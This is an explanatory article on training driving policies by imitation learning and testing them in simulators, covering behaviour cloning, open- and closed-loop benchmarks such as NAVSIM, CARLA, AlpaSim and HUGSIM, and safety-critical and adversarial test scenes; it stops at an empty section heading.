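# Safety testing of imitation-learned driving policies in simulation

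## What is an imitation-learned driving policy, and why test it in simulation?

An imitation-learned driving policy is a computer program that has learned to drive from examples of driving instead of following hand-written rules. It turns a car's sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed commands. Training adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its output resembles what an expert, either a human driver or another program, did in the same situations. Researchers usually test such a policy in a simulator, which models the street, the traffic and the car in software, before it drives on public roads. The car that the policy drives is called the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from everything else that moves in the scene.

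### One drive, moment by moment

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a crossroads in a simulated town, and its route turns right. The policy receives an observation at every tick of the simulator's clock. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small policy that runs at 20 ticks a second in CARLA, an open-source simulator of town driving. Each observation contains the last quarter of a second of footage from a forward camera, a bird's-eye grid of laser returns, the car's speed and acceleration, and 25 points spaced two metres apart along the middle of the lane ahead.

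A camera image of a crossroads doesn't show where the passenger wants to go, so the policy also needs a route instruction. In *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) used a route planner that searches the street network for a way to the goal and passes on only "left", "right" or "straight" for each intersection. These commands contain no geometry, so they provide less information than an ordinary satellite navigation system. Other policies take a line of points, as Kieto's does, or a sentence of text.

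*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for further training driving policies in simulation, distinguishes two common kinds of policy: those that output a control action and those that output waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at successive moments. Kieto's policy is the first kind and outputs throttle, brake and steering. The policy in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) outputs 64 waypoints, each with a position and a heading, spaced a tenth of a second apart, so one output covers a little over six seconds of driving.

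A waypoint policy plans a path, and a separate piece of software, the controller, compares that path with the car's current position and speed to calculate the steering, throttle and brake needed to follow it. One simple and widely used design, the PID controller, computes its correction from the current deviation, the accumulated past deviation and the rate at which the deviation is changing. Testing a waypoint policy therefore always tests its controller too, and the car can still end up on the kerb if the controller follows a good plan badly.

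The simulator then moves the ego vehicle and the other road users, produces the next observation, and the cycle repeats. A waypoint policy normally follows only the first part of each plan before a new plan replaces it. A rollout is one simulated drive from a given start. At 20 ticks a second, a one-minute rollout contains 1,200 decisions, each of which helps determine what the policy receives at the next tick.

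### Behaviour cloning and its loss

The plainest way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning: record pairs of situation and expert action, then fit the policy to them by supervised learning, the same technique that teaches a program to label photographs. In a survey of driving models, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective in a general form, which in slightly simplified notation is

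$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th recorded observation, $y_i$ is the expert's action or path, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's output is from the expert's. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss over all $N$ examples small.

For a policy that outputs steering and acceleration, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, used a weighted sum of squared errors:

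$$\ell = (\hat s - s)^2 + \lambda\,(\hat u - u)^2$$

Here $s$ and $u$ are the expert's steering and acceleration, $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the policy's, and $\lambda$ sets how much acceleration counts relative to steering. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and acceleration runs from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). In an invented example with $\lambda = 0.5$, if the expert's steering is 0.10 and acceleration is 0.50 while the policy outputs 0.14 and 0.40, the loss is 0.0016 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0066.

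The training loss depends on the form of the policy's output. Policies built on language models often represent a path as a string of discrete tokens, and training penalises them for assigning low probability to the expert's tokens. For the Alpamayo models, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, training instead mixes a recorded action $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and teaches the network to predict the direction from the noise to the action, $a - \epsilon$. During a drive, the network starts from noise and moves step by step towards a path. This method is newer, but it still trains the network to reproduce the recorded action.

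None of these formulas has a term for roads or pedestrians. In the example above, a steering error of 0.04 receives the same penalty whether it turns the car towards the kerb or away from it. Yang and colleagues similarly note that two paths can be equally far from the expert's even when one is smooth and the other involves hard braking and acceleration for no reason.

The recordings also cover only the situations that the expert got into. Whatever loss is used, a policy's small mistakes carry the car into other situations, where its mistakes can grow. Low error on recorded frames therefore shows that the policy copies the expert well in the expert's situations but, as Kieto stresses, does not by itself establish that the policy can drive.

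### Human experts and programmed experts

In their simulation experiments, Codevilla and colleagues recorded a person driving through a town with a first-person view and a physical steering wheel and pedals. The driver pressed buttons on the wheel to mark intended turns, stayed below 60 km/h and tried to avoid collisions, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A policy can't learn from recordings what the expert doesn't demonstrate, so even a perfect copy of this driver would run red lights.

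Human labels also depend on the equipment. Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, recorded twelve people driving with a gaming steering wheel. Kieto used a keyboard for manual driving. Because a key is either down or up, his software smooths the keypresses into a plausible steering signal and stores that as the "expert action".

A programmed expert can drive using the simulator's own record of the scene instead of camera images, as CARLA's autopilot did when it drove the examples for Kieto's released policy. Da Col and colleagues train an expert on maps and the outlines of other road users by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward. This saves computation because the simulator does not have to draw images. A privileged teacher is a program that labels situations using exact simulator information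 that the policy does not receive. It can label as many situations as needed, including bad ones that nobody would ask a human driver to enter.

An expert with exact information can react to things the policy cannot observe. This breaks an assumption of behaviour cloning, stated explicitly by Codevilla and colleagues, that the observation contains enough to explain the expert's action. For example, the expert might brake for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked van. The policy's camera shows a van and an empty road, but the training example pairs that image with hard braking. Da Col and colleagues mention one earlier system, LEAD, that avoids this by restricting its programmed expert to what the policy could perceive. The expert and the policy can also have different route information. Kieto's autopilot chose its turns at random, while the lane points supplied to the policy followed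 the first branch on the map, so the two could disagree just before a junction.

### From ALVINN to pre-trained driving models

Histories of the method usually begin with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Pomerleau (1989) built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted van. The network was tiny by present standards, with 29 hidden units. It took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image, and chose how sharply to turn from 45 options. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road pictures for which a program had computed the correct steering, so it did not imitate a driver.

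Imitation of a human came a year later, when Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* a network that learned in under five minutes while a person drove. Each camera image was an input, and the person's steering direction at that moment was the target. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* noted that a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it. Pomerleau therefore shifted each image sideways in software to produce 14 extra views from displaced positions, each with a corrected steering direction.

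At a fork, ALVINN's network could favour both roads at once and swing between them, because nothing in the image determined which one to take. Conditional imitation learning (Codevilla et al., 2018) addressed this by recording the driver's intention along with the action. Training then fits $\pi_\theta(o_i, c_i)$, where $c_i$ is one of four commands: follow the road, or go left, straight or right at the next intersection. Because a network can learn to ignore a command that is just another input, Codevilla et al. also built a version with a separate output branch for each command, where the command selects the branch.

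The models of 2025 and 2026 start differently. *Alpamayo-R1* adapts Cosmos-Reason, a network already trained on images and text, to driving. It writes a short explanation of its decision and then produces a path. In an August 2026 developer post, NVIDIA describes a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters and takes input from up to seven cameras. Both models went through supervised training on driving examples, or build on models that did, before reinforcement learning.

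Yang and colleagues find that designs across the field differ a good deal, but they "largely rely on imitation learning" for their initial competence, which other kinds of training then refine.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, is a partial exception. Its camera policy still learns by imitation in the last step, but instead of human paths it copies a privileged teacher trained by reinforcement learning.

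### Why researchers test in simulation

The first reason to test in simulation is that a simulated crash hurts no one and damages nothing. Codevilla and colleagues also trained a policy to drive a physical one-fifth-scale truck, and they drove most variants of the policy around the course three times. They ran one variant only once, "to avoid breaking the truck". A full-sized car could injure or kill people. Dosovitskiy and colleagues name a child running into the road as a scene too dangerous to stage physically, but tests should include scenes like it. When a car hits a pedestrian in their simulator, the software deletes the pedestrian and places a new one somewhere else.

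Being able to repeat a test matters almost as much. A simulator can start two policies at the same point, with the same destination and weather, so any difference between the drives is more likely to come from the policies than it would be on a public road. In the truck experiment, most of the training data came from sunny days, but the tests took place under overcast skies. In CARLA, researchers can set the weather. The simulator also makes it easy to reserve places for testing. Codevilla and colleagues trained in one simulated town and tested in another.

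A simulator also holds the correct state of the scene at every moment. CARLA gives the exact position and outline of every moving object, registers collisions, and measures how much of the ego vehicle's footprint lies over a pavement or a lane for oncoming traffic. A program can therefore count infractions without a human observer. An infraction is any event that a test counts against the policy, such as a collision, leaving the road or running a red light. Whoever designs the test chooses which events count. Cui and colleagues counted collisions, crossing into the opposite lane and driving onto the kerb. In the first CARLA experiments, the policies were free to ignore traffic lights and speed limits.

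A closed-loop test executes the policy's output, so each action affects what happens next. This requires a real or simulated vehicle. An open-loop test is cheaper because it compares the policy's output with the expert's frame by frame on recorded drives, but the output never moves the car. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts an existing driver-assistance model to simulated driving, treats open-loop scores as only a weak indicator of closed-loop ability.

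### What the simulator leaves out

Simulated streets do not look quite like real ones. Pomerleau found early on that differences between his artificial pictures and real camera images often led to poor driving on actual roads. Artists built CARLA's towns from 3D models. Newer simulators such as AlpaSim and HUGSIM instead use neural reconstruction, which learns a 3D scene from real recordings and renders new camera views from it. The simulated car is also simplified. *DriveZero*, for instance, moves its ego vehicle with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel and calculates the motion from speed and steering angle, without tyre forces.

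The other road users are harder to simulate realistically. Under log replay, they repeat their real, recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, a replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed and may hit the ego vehicle. A car that enters the recording late can appear on top of an ego vehicle that has strayed from the recorded route. For training, *DriveZero* guards against this by adding a late arrival only if the ego vehicle is within 5 metres of its recorded position and about 20 degrees of its recorded heading, and only if the late arrival would not hit any road user already there.

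Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. It often follows a simple rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and from the distance and relative speed of the car in front. A car following such a rule will brake behind a slow ego vehicle, but the rule does not model courtesy or impatience. Simulators can also combine reactive traffic with log replay. In Xiaomi's training set-up, most background cars follow such a rule while pedestrians are replayed from logs, so a pedestrian will not step back from an approaching car. According to Xiaomi's report, neither replayed nor rule-based traffic responds as real drivers do. The report describes a third option, in which copies of the policy under training drive some of the other cars.

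## How is a policy put through a simulated test?

Tests of driving policies differ mainly in whether the policy's plan moves the ego vehicle, as it does in closed-loop but not open-loop tests. NAVSIM falls between the two and is now the main benchmark for developing and comparing driving models, according to *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It takes far less computation than a closed-loop test, so it matters a lot whether its scores predict how a policy will drive.

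### Open-loop scoring on recorded drives

An open-loop test starts from a log of human driving. For each chosen frame, the tester gives the policy the recorded camera images, the car's recent motion and a command such as "left", and collects the path that the policy plans. The software compares this path with the one that the human driver took over the next few seconds. The usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE), which Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, write as

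$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert \hat p_h - p_h\rVert_2$$

Here $\hat p_h$ is the $h$-th planned waypoint, $p_h$ is the car's recorded position at the same moment, and $H$ is the number of waypoints. If a plan's four waypoints are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 metres from the recorded positions, its ADE is 0.5 metres.

This kind of test uses real images, and because each frame is scored separately, a computer cluster can process thousands at once. But every frame starts where a competent human driver had put the car, so the test doesn't measure whether the policy could recover after drifting half a metre off course.

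The car's recent motion also predicts much of the human driver's path. On a straight road, a policy that ignores its cameras and continues at the same speed will stay close to that path. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) points out that displacement errors tend to favour such trivial baselines. The widely used nuScenes collection of recorded drives contains a disproportionate amount of straight driving.

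Open-loop testing can hide large differences between planners. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared DrivoR, a camera-based planner that scores candidate paths, with two planners that receive no camera images, on the same 14 scenes in both open and closed loop. The gap between DrivoR and the other two was much larger in closed loop, even though the closed-loop drives were not longer than the open-loop ones. After the first step of a closed-loop drive, the planners could no longer rely on a human driver's recorded speed and motion, because the simulator had updated those values to match their own driving.

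Policies that generate a path from random noise can produce different plans from the same frame. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 plans per scene from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. With four cameras, a randomly chosen plan had an average ADE of 1.98 metres, while the best of the 16 averaged 0.68 metres. An open-loop result for such a policy means little unless the tester states how many plans were drawn and which one was scored.

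### NAVSIM: one plan, then a few more

NAVSIM's first version tests a policy on real images, but scores its plan by simulating the outcome instead of comparing it with the human's path. The policy receives one recorded frame and plans four seconds of driving. Software then moves a simplified model of the car along the plan on an overhead map, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. It checks whether the car would hit anything, leave the drivable area or fail to make progress, and combines these checks into a single number called the PDM score (PDMS). A safe plan can therefore score well even if it differs from the human's, and a plan that clips a parked car loses points even if it stays close to the human's path.

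The policy receives no new image during those four seconds and cannot revise its plan, so Yang and colleagues classify NAVSIM's first version as an open-loop test with simulation-based metrics.

Cao and colleagues designed the second version to test recovery from small deviations without running a full simulation, a method they call pseudo-simulation. They do most of the work before testing any policy. For each recorded frame, they find where the human driver was four seconds later and choose alternative positions around that point. These are spaced every half metre to the side, up to two metres each way, and every five metres along the road, as far as a car could plausibly have got by braking or accelerating at 4 m/s². They give each position a heading and a motion history from a similar human drive. They discard positions that already break a rule, such as those off the road, and use neural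 reconstruction to render what the cameras would see from the rest. Building the reconstruction takes one to two hours per scene.

The test itself has two stages. In the first, the policy plans four seconds from the real frame, and software scores the plan much as in version 1, except that background cars now follow the Intelligent Driver Model and can brake for the ego vehicle. Pedestrians still repeat their recordings. In the second stage, the policy makes a new four-second plan from each of the rendered views. The final score is

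$$s = s_1\sum_i \hat w_i\, s_2^i,\qquad \hat w_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $s_1$ is the first-stage score, $s_2^i$ is the score from view $i$, $x_i$ is the position of that view, and $\hat x$ is the point where the policy's first plan ended. The weight $w_i$ shrinks quickly with distance, so views near the place where the policy was heading count most.

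Suppose three views lie side by side, half a metre apart, and the first plan ends exactly at the middle one. With distances in metres and the default $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the middle view has a weight of 1 and each neighbour about 0.29. Normalised, the weights are 0.64 for the middle view and 0.18 for each neighbour. If the policy scores 0.9 from the middle, 0.8 from the left and 0 from the right, where its plan leaves the road, the second-stage score is about 0.72. Multiplying this by a first-stage score of 0.9 would give a total of 0.65.

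In the design of Cao and colleagues, every policy gets the same follow-up images, and its first-stage behaviour affects only the weights given to them, although Yang and colleagues describe the views themselves as depending on that behaviour. A policy therefore never receives a view that its own driving produced. The test can show that a policy plans badly from a metre to the left, but not whether the policy would have ended up there or what would happen on the third and fourth plans.

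Cao and colleagues checked whether rendered images make a policy look worse than it is. They tested LTF, a camera-based planner trained only on real images, on real first-stage frames and then on rendered copies of the same views. Its score fell from 62.3 to 61.0, although its internal map of the surroundings became noticeably less accurate. On rendered views from the displaced positions, the score fell to 44.2. The map was about equally accurate in the two rendered sets, so the unfamiliar positions probably account for most of the drop.

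### Closed loop in a game engine

In a closed-loop test, the cycle of observation, planning and movement repeats until the car finishes its route or the test stops it. CARLA renders each observation with a game engine, and the surrounding traffic can react to the car.

Bench2Drive is the standard set of closed-loop tests in CARLA. Its 220 short routes cover 44 kinds of scenario, an average of five each. The difficulty of each route comes from scripted events, such as an obstacle in the lane or a pedestrian crossing. Short routes make it easier to tell which event caused a failure, and they allow results to be broken down by skill. For example, the policy in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) succeeds on 76% of the routes overall, but on 93% of those that require emergency braking and only 50% of those that require giving way.

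A policy that does well on short routes may do poorly on long ones. On Bench2Drive, which has short routes, HiP-AD, a six-camera planner, scores 86.8, slightly above the 84.2 of TransFuser++, a planner with a camera and a laser scanner. On Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with long routes, Ling and colleagues list HiP-AD at 7 and TransFuser++ at 23. Lower scores are expected because long routes give every policy more chances to go wrong, but the order of the two planners also changes. Long routes also take a lot of computing time. A full Longest6 v2 run of SimLingo, a driving model built on a language model, took 119 hours of GPU time.

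When a policy trained on real camera footage fails in CARLA, the cause may be the simulator's unfamiliar, artificial graphics more than the policy's driving. A policy trained in CARLA has an advantage because it was trained on those graphics. Gao and colleagues leave CARLA out of their study for a related reason: a policy can become too closely fitted to its artificial graphics and its small stock of scripted situations.

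### Closed loop in reconstructed streets

HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey run the same cycle in neural reconstructions of real drives, each lasting about 20 to 100 seconds. Policies trained on real images can therefore be tested without game-engine graphics, although the rendered images still differ from camera footage.

The other road users are less lifelike than the streets, and they behave differently in each simulator.

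| Benchmark | Source of the images | Other road users | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | CARLA game engine | Reactive traffic and scripted events | 220 routes |
| HUGSIM | Reconstructions of nuScenes and other recordings | Scripted vehicles inserted in most scenarios, some steered at the ego vehicle | 436 scenarios |
| AlpaSim (2026 challenge track) | Reconstructions of NVIDIA's recordings | Log replay | 433 scenes in *Lao Siji*'s local test |
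| Odyssey (non-reactive board) | Reconstructions of real drives | No reaction to the ego vehicle | 100 routes |

Traffic in HUGSIM strongly affects its scores. Gao and colleagues found inserted vehicles in 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of these vehicles steers to collide with the ego vehicle. They replayed the recorded human drive, which cannot respond to inserted vehicles, and it scored 0.88 in scenarios without them and 0.15 in scenarios with them. A policy's overall HUGSIM score therefore largely measures how well it handles these scripted vehicles.

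A planner without camera input can do surprisingly well on part of HUGSIM. *Driving on Memory* reports that such a planner scored 32.2% on its nuScenes scenarios, in drives of up to 56 seconds, compared with 36.4% for the camera-based DrivoR. The paper attributes this to the scenarios involving little interaction with moving traffic.

Log replay in AlpaSim produces odd incentives. In one experiment, *Lao Siji* made its policy stop where the human driver had stopped and wait for the same length of time, but found no measurable gain. The scoring software does not check traffic lights, so stopping at a red light does not improve the score. If the policy then sets off a little late, the replayed car behind drives into it. A good AlpaSim score is evidence that a policy can follow a route and stay on the road among traffic that does not react to it, but much weaker evidence about waiting, yielding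 or negotiating with other drivers.

### Whether the cheaper tests predict closed-loop driving

Some policies score well in open loop but fail to carry that performance into closed-loop driving, which *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the "open-loop to closed-loop gap". The size of the gap depends heavily on the open-loop measure.

Displacement error is the open-loop metric that predicts closed-loop driving worst. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared it with Bench2Drive driving scores for seven methods and found no correlation. A moderate correlation could easily go undetected with only seven methods, but Cao and colleagues also found almost no correlation across 83 planners.

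Scores that check for collisions and road edges track closed-loop results better. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found that PDMS, one such score, tracked closed-loop scores more closely than the older open-loop score of nuPlan, a simulator and dataset for planning research. Shortening the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to 4 raised the correlation further. This makes sense, since a four-second plan doesn't show how a policy handles the consequences ten seconds later. Letting the background cars react made little difference to the correlation.

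*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* also found a positive relationship between PDMS and Bench2Drive scores, but with clear reversals in the ranking. It attributes these reversals to the trade-off between safety and progress, since the two benchmarks reward caution to different degrees.

The strongest result for a test that needs less computation comes from Cao and colleagues, who compared their two-stage method, pseudo-simulation, with eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan. Across 37 rule-based and 46 learned planners, the correlation between pseudo-simulation and closed-loop scores was 0.89, against 0.83 for a single-stage test. A straight-line fit therefore accounts for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores with the two-stage method and 70% with the single-stage test ($R^2$ of about 0.8 and 0.7). Pseudo-simulation needed about 13 plans per scenario, compared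 with 80 for the closed-loop drive. With a quarter of the rendered views, the correlation still exceeded 0.85.

These figures are limited evidence for two reasons. First, the planners in that experiment received exact object positions and detailed maps instead of camera images, so the result supports the scheme of displaced starts and weights but doesn't directly establish that the test predicts how camera-based policies drive. Second, the 83 planners ranged from learned models to baselines that hold their current motion constant. A high correlation is easier to get across such a range than among several good planners, which are what most leaderboard users want to choose between. Cao and colleagues make no claim about correlation with driving on real roads.

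A comparison of camera-based policies in *Lao Siji* looks much less favourable. It covers six policies with NAVSIM scores, which also drove in three closed-loop simulators:

| Policy | Trained in AlpaSim? | NAVSIM v1 (PDMS) | NAVSIM v2 (EPDMS) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
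| AutoVLA | No | 89.5 | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 88.6 | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.5 | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | No | 82.0 | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

DrivoR has the highest score on NAVSIM version 1, at 93.7, but scores only 0.349 on AlpaSim. The Lao Siji policy reaches 0.907 on AlpaSim despite a lower NAVSIM score of 88.5. DrivoR ranks fourth of the six policies in all three closed-loop simulators. Gao and colleagues find a similar gap for turns alone, where planners that succeed in 86–95% of NAVSIM's samples pass only 9–68% in closed loop.

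Two of the six policies, Lao Siji and py123d_garage, were trained in AlpaSim, so their scores there benefit from familiarity with the simulator. The 0.907 also comes from a development set of 433 scenes. None of these were in the training data, but the researchers used them to choose the recipe and the version they submitted, which tends to inflate the score.

The four policies without AlpaSim training, however, rank in the same order on HUGSIM, Odyssey and NAVSIM version 2, with WA-JEPA first, followed by DrivoR, AutoVLA and openpilot. Openpilot ranks first on AlpaSim, but it ran there with an added software layer that controls its speed. When the researchers sent its raw plans straight to the car's controller, it scored 0.245, behind DrivoR and WA-JEPA. Four policies are too few to establish a correlation, and *Lao Siji* declines to compute one even for six. The version 2 scores also come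 from the version 1 test set, and Cao and colleagues advise against reporting them on that set without the second stage.

Still, NAVSIM may be reasonably good at ordering policies that learned only from recordings. Its weakness seems to be in comparing them with policies that had closed-loop training. It ranks the two such policies below AutoVLA, but both beat AutoVLA comfortably in every closed-loop simulator, including the two in which neither was trained. The comparison on Odyssey is not entirely clean, since Lao Siji's training logs overlap with 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes and py123d_garage received target points from the recorded route. If this pattern holds for more policies, researchers can't rely on NAVSIM to find out whether training on a policy's own driving reduces failures.

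### Ordinary routes

The choice of test situations matters as much as the type of loop. The simplest option is to sample ordinary drives, as AlpaSim's challenge does. This gives a fair idea of how well a policy handles everyday driving and exposes basic defects. For instance, the Lao Siji policy averages 0.96 on urban lane following but 0.72 on left turns.

Ordinary drives contain few dangerous moments. Xu, Ding and colleagues note in *SafeBench* that testing on naturalistic traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. A policy can complete several hundred ordinary scenes without encountering a child who runs into the road, and its score would then not measure how it responds to that situation.

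### Safety-critical events

Testers can instead collect or build dangerous situations. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) took its events from Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars. It inserts a stopped car, an oncoming car or a car crossing from the side into reconstructed nuScenes streets and lets the policy drive. According to the summary by Gao and colleagues, UniAD, a planner that had done well in open-loop tests on nuScenes, collided in 89% of the runs, and another planner, VAD, in 93%. Both planners had detected the other vehicles accurately, so the failure was mainly in how they responded to them.

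Another approach is to search existing recordings for hard cases. *Centaur* (2025) built a set called navsafe from NAVSIM's test data by sorting clips by how well a leading planner performed on them, matching them to the types of pre-crash situation listed by the US road safety agency, and checking the results by hand. The events are real, but the selection leans towards situations that one planner handled poorly. As in other NAVSIM tests, the policy submits a plan but never drives.

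NavSafe-∞, a separate benchmark despite the similar name, runs in closed loop and covers 28 kinds of safety-critical event. The best of 20 learned policies succeeds in 62% of cases, while a rule-based planner succeeds in 81%. Gao and colleagues add that improvements in open-loop scores did not reliably carry over to the benchmark. Rule-based planners in such comparisons often read exact positions from the simulator, as the ones on NAVSIM's leaderboard and in CARLA do, so part of the gap may come from better information. Still, the learned policies are weak in such events, and separate results for each kind of event can show which ones cause trouble. The results can't be used to estimate how often a policy would crash in a year of driving, because the benchmark's designers decided how common each event is.

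Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, isolate a single reaction. They take a real frame and draw a pedestrian or a stationary car into it, directly on the path that the human driver went on to take, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The object stands where the car would arrive in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The policy plans once for the original frame and once for the edited one. The researchers then score both plans in the edited scene:

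$$\Delta P = P(y^{E}; S^{E}) - P(y^{O}; S^{E})$$

Here $y^E$ is the plan for the edited frame, $y^O$ is the plan for the original frame, $S^E$ is the scene with the object in it, and $P$ is the share of plans that avoid an at-fault collision and, where map data exist, stay on the road. The second term shows what would happen if the policy ignored the object, so the difference measures how much the policy's reaction to it helped.

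Four of the six models tested hardly reacted to pedestrians. Their safety scores rose by less than one percentage point in every pedestrian test except one, where the rise was about two points. Alpamayo 1.5 did better, but 62% of its plans were unsafe even in its best case, a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead.

Many of these collisions were avoidable. At 20 km/h, an object two seconds ahead is about 11 metres away, and a car braking at 8 m/s² stops within 2 metres once the brakes are on. The results barely changed when the researchers removed cases where even this braking would fail. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so visibility wasn't the problem either. The Alpamayo models often mentioned the pedestrian in their written reasoning but still planned to drive on.

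ReactBench-AD scores single four-second plans, so it is an open-loop test. A policy in a moving car would plan again a fraction of a second later, when the pedestrian is larger in the image, and might brake then. The benchmark shows that the first plan after a hazard appears is usually inadequate. A closed-loop test would be needed to measure how often the car hits someone.

### Paired routes

When a policy fails in an unusual scene, the cause may be an awkward junction or heavy traffic rather than the unusual element. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses this by building CARLA routes in pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic, but the second changes one thing, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal or a familiar obstacle with an unfamiliar one. The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of change, and the routes average 219 metres.

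The pairing also addresses a problem with older CARLA benchmarks, which test policies on the same kinds of scenario that appear in their training data, so a policy can score well from memory. On *Fail2Drive*, the success rate of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms from the familiar routes to the changed ones. SimLingo, for example, went from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% in relative terms.

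Newer models do better without closing the gap. The results in *AutoAgent0* (2026) include BevAD, another camera-based planner, which went from 83.3% to 68.7%.

A scene can also be impossible to drive safely, in which case failing it doesn't reveal a flaw in the policy. To check for this, Gerstenecker and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert with exact knowledge of the scene, and it succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes. They had extended the expert to cover these scenarios, so the figure shows that the routes can be driven safely, not that rules generalise better than learning.

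The pairs can also help locate the cause of a failure. PlanT 2.0 is a learned planner that receives exact object positions, so perception errors can't explain why its combined score dropped by 69.5% when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. The researchers think the model was fitted too closely to the sizes and positions of the objects in its training data. In another test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The scores of the four strongest models fell from around 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose laser scanner measures the wall as a solid surface.

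A paired test is the clearest way to attribute a failure to one factor, but it covers only the factors that somebody thought to vary. The 22.8% figure is an average over 17 changes that the designers picked because they expected them to cause trouble, so it doesn't measure how much worse a policy would drive in an unfamiliar city. The designers also say that results from their simulator may not transfer directly to real roads.

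### Adversarial search

An adversarial search hands the job of inventing trouble to an algorithm. Challenger, a method that works on nuScenes recordings, is a fairly simple example, and *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses it as one of its tests. The search starts with an ordinary recorded drive and looks for a path for another vehicle that brings it as close as possible to the ego vehicle without a collision. In a simplified form,

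$$\min_{a}\ \min_t\ d(a_t, e_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a_t,e_t)\ge\delta\ \text{ for all } t$$

where $a_t$ is the other vehicle's position at time $t$, $e_t$ is the ego vehicle's recorded position, $d$ is the gap between the two vehicles, and $\delta$ is a small safety margin.

In an invented example, the recorded car drives straight ahead and the search tries three ways for a neighbouring car to cut in. The first leaves a gap of 3 metres, the second leaves 0.8 metres, and the third causes a crash. The search rejects the third and ranks the second highest. The testers then discard the scene if a car on the recorded path wouldn't get through safely. Otherwise, Challenger generates a video of the altered scene for each camera, and the policy receives the images and plans a path. A plan that keeps the recorded speed and line clears the other car by 0.8 metres, but one that speeds up or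 drifts towards it ends in a collision. This last step replays the scene in open loop, so the other car doesn't adjust to what the policy does.

Without the check against the recorded path, the search would soon find crashes that no driver could avoid. But the method looks for scenes that leave the recorded human driver little room, and the policy under test may have quite different weaknesses.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* instead tailors its scenes to a particular planner. During the search, it replaces the planner with a surrogate, a separate network trained to reproduce the planner's behaviour. It also pairs each scene with an evasive path so the planner can later learn from the failure. *CriticalScenes* (2026) similarly builds collision courses from ordinary recordings and supplies a demonstration of how to avoid each one.

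A search can find failures that no designer would have thought of, and a single avoidable crash proves that a weakness exists. The number of crashes is much harder to interpret, because it depends on how long the search ran and how much freedom it had. Ranking planners on scenes aimed at one of them is also unfair. Gerstenecker and colleagues also object that these methods mostly produce simple situations in which another road user behaves badly. A search over the paths of other cars cannot produce other kinds of hazard, such as a picture of a road printed on a wall.

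## Which failures are counted, and when is the policy at fault?

Benchmarks differ widely in which failures they count. CARLA's public leaderboard has one of the longer lists. Its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* covers collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, driving off the road, running red lights and stop signs, failing to give way to an emergency vehicle, and driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. The AlpaSim challenge has a much shorter list and, according to *Lao Siji*, gives a drive zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more to the side of its route.

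### Collisions

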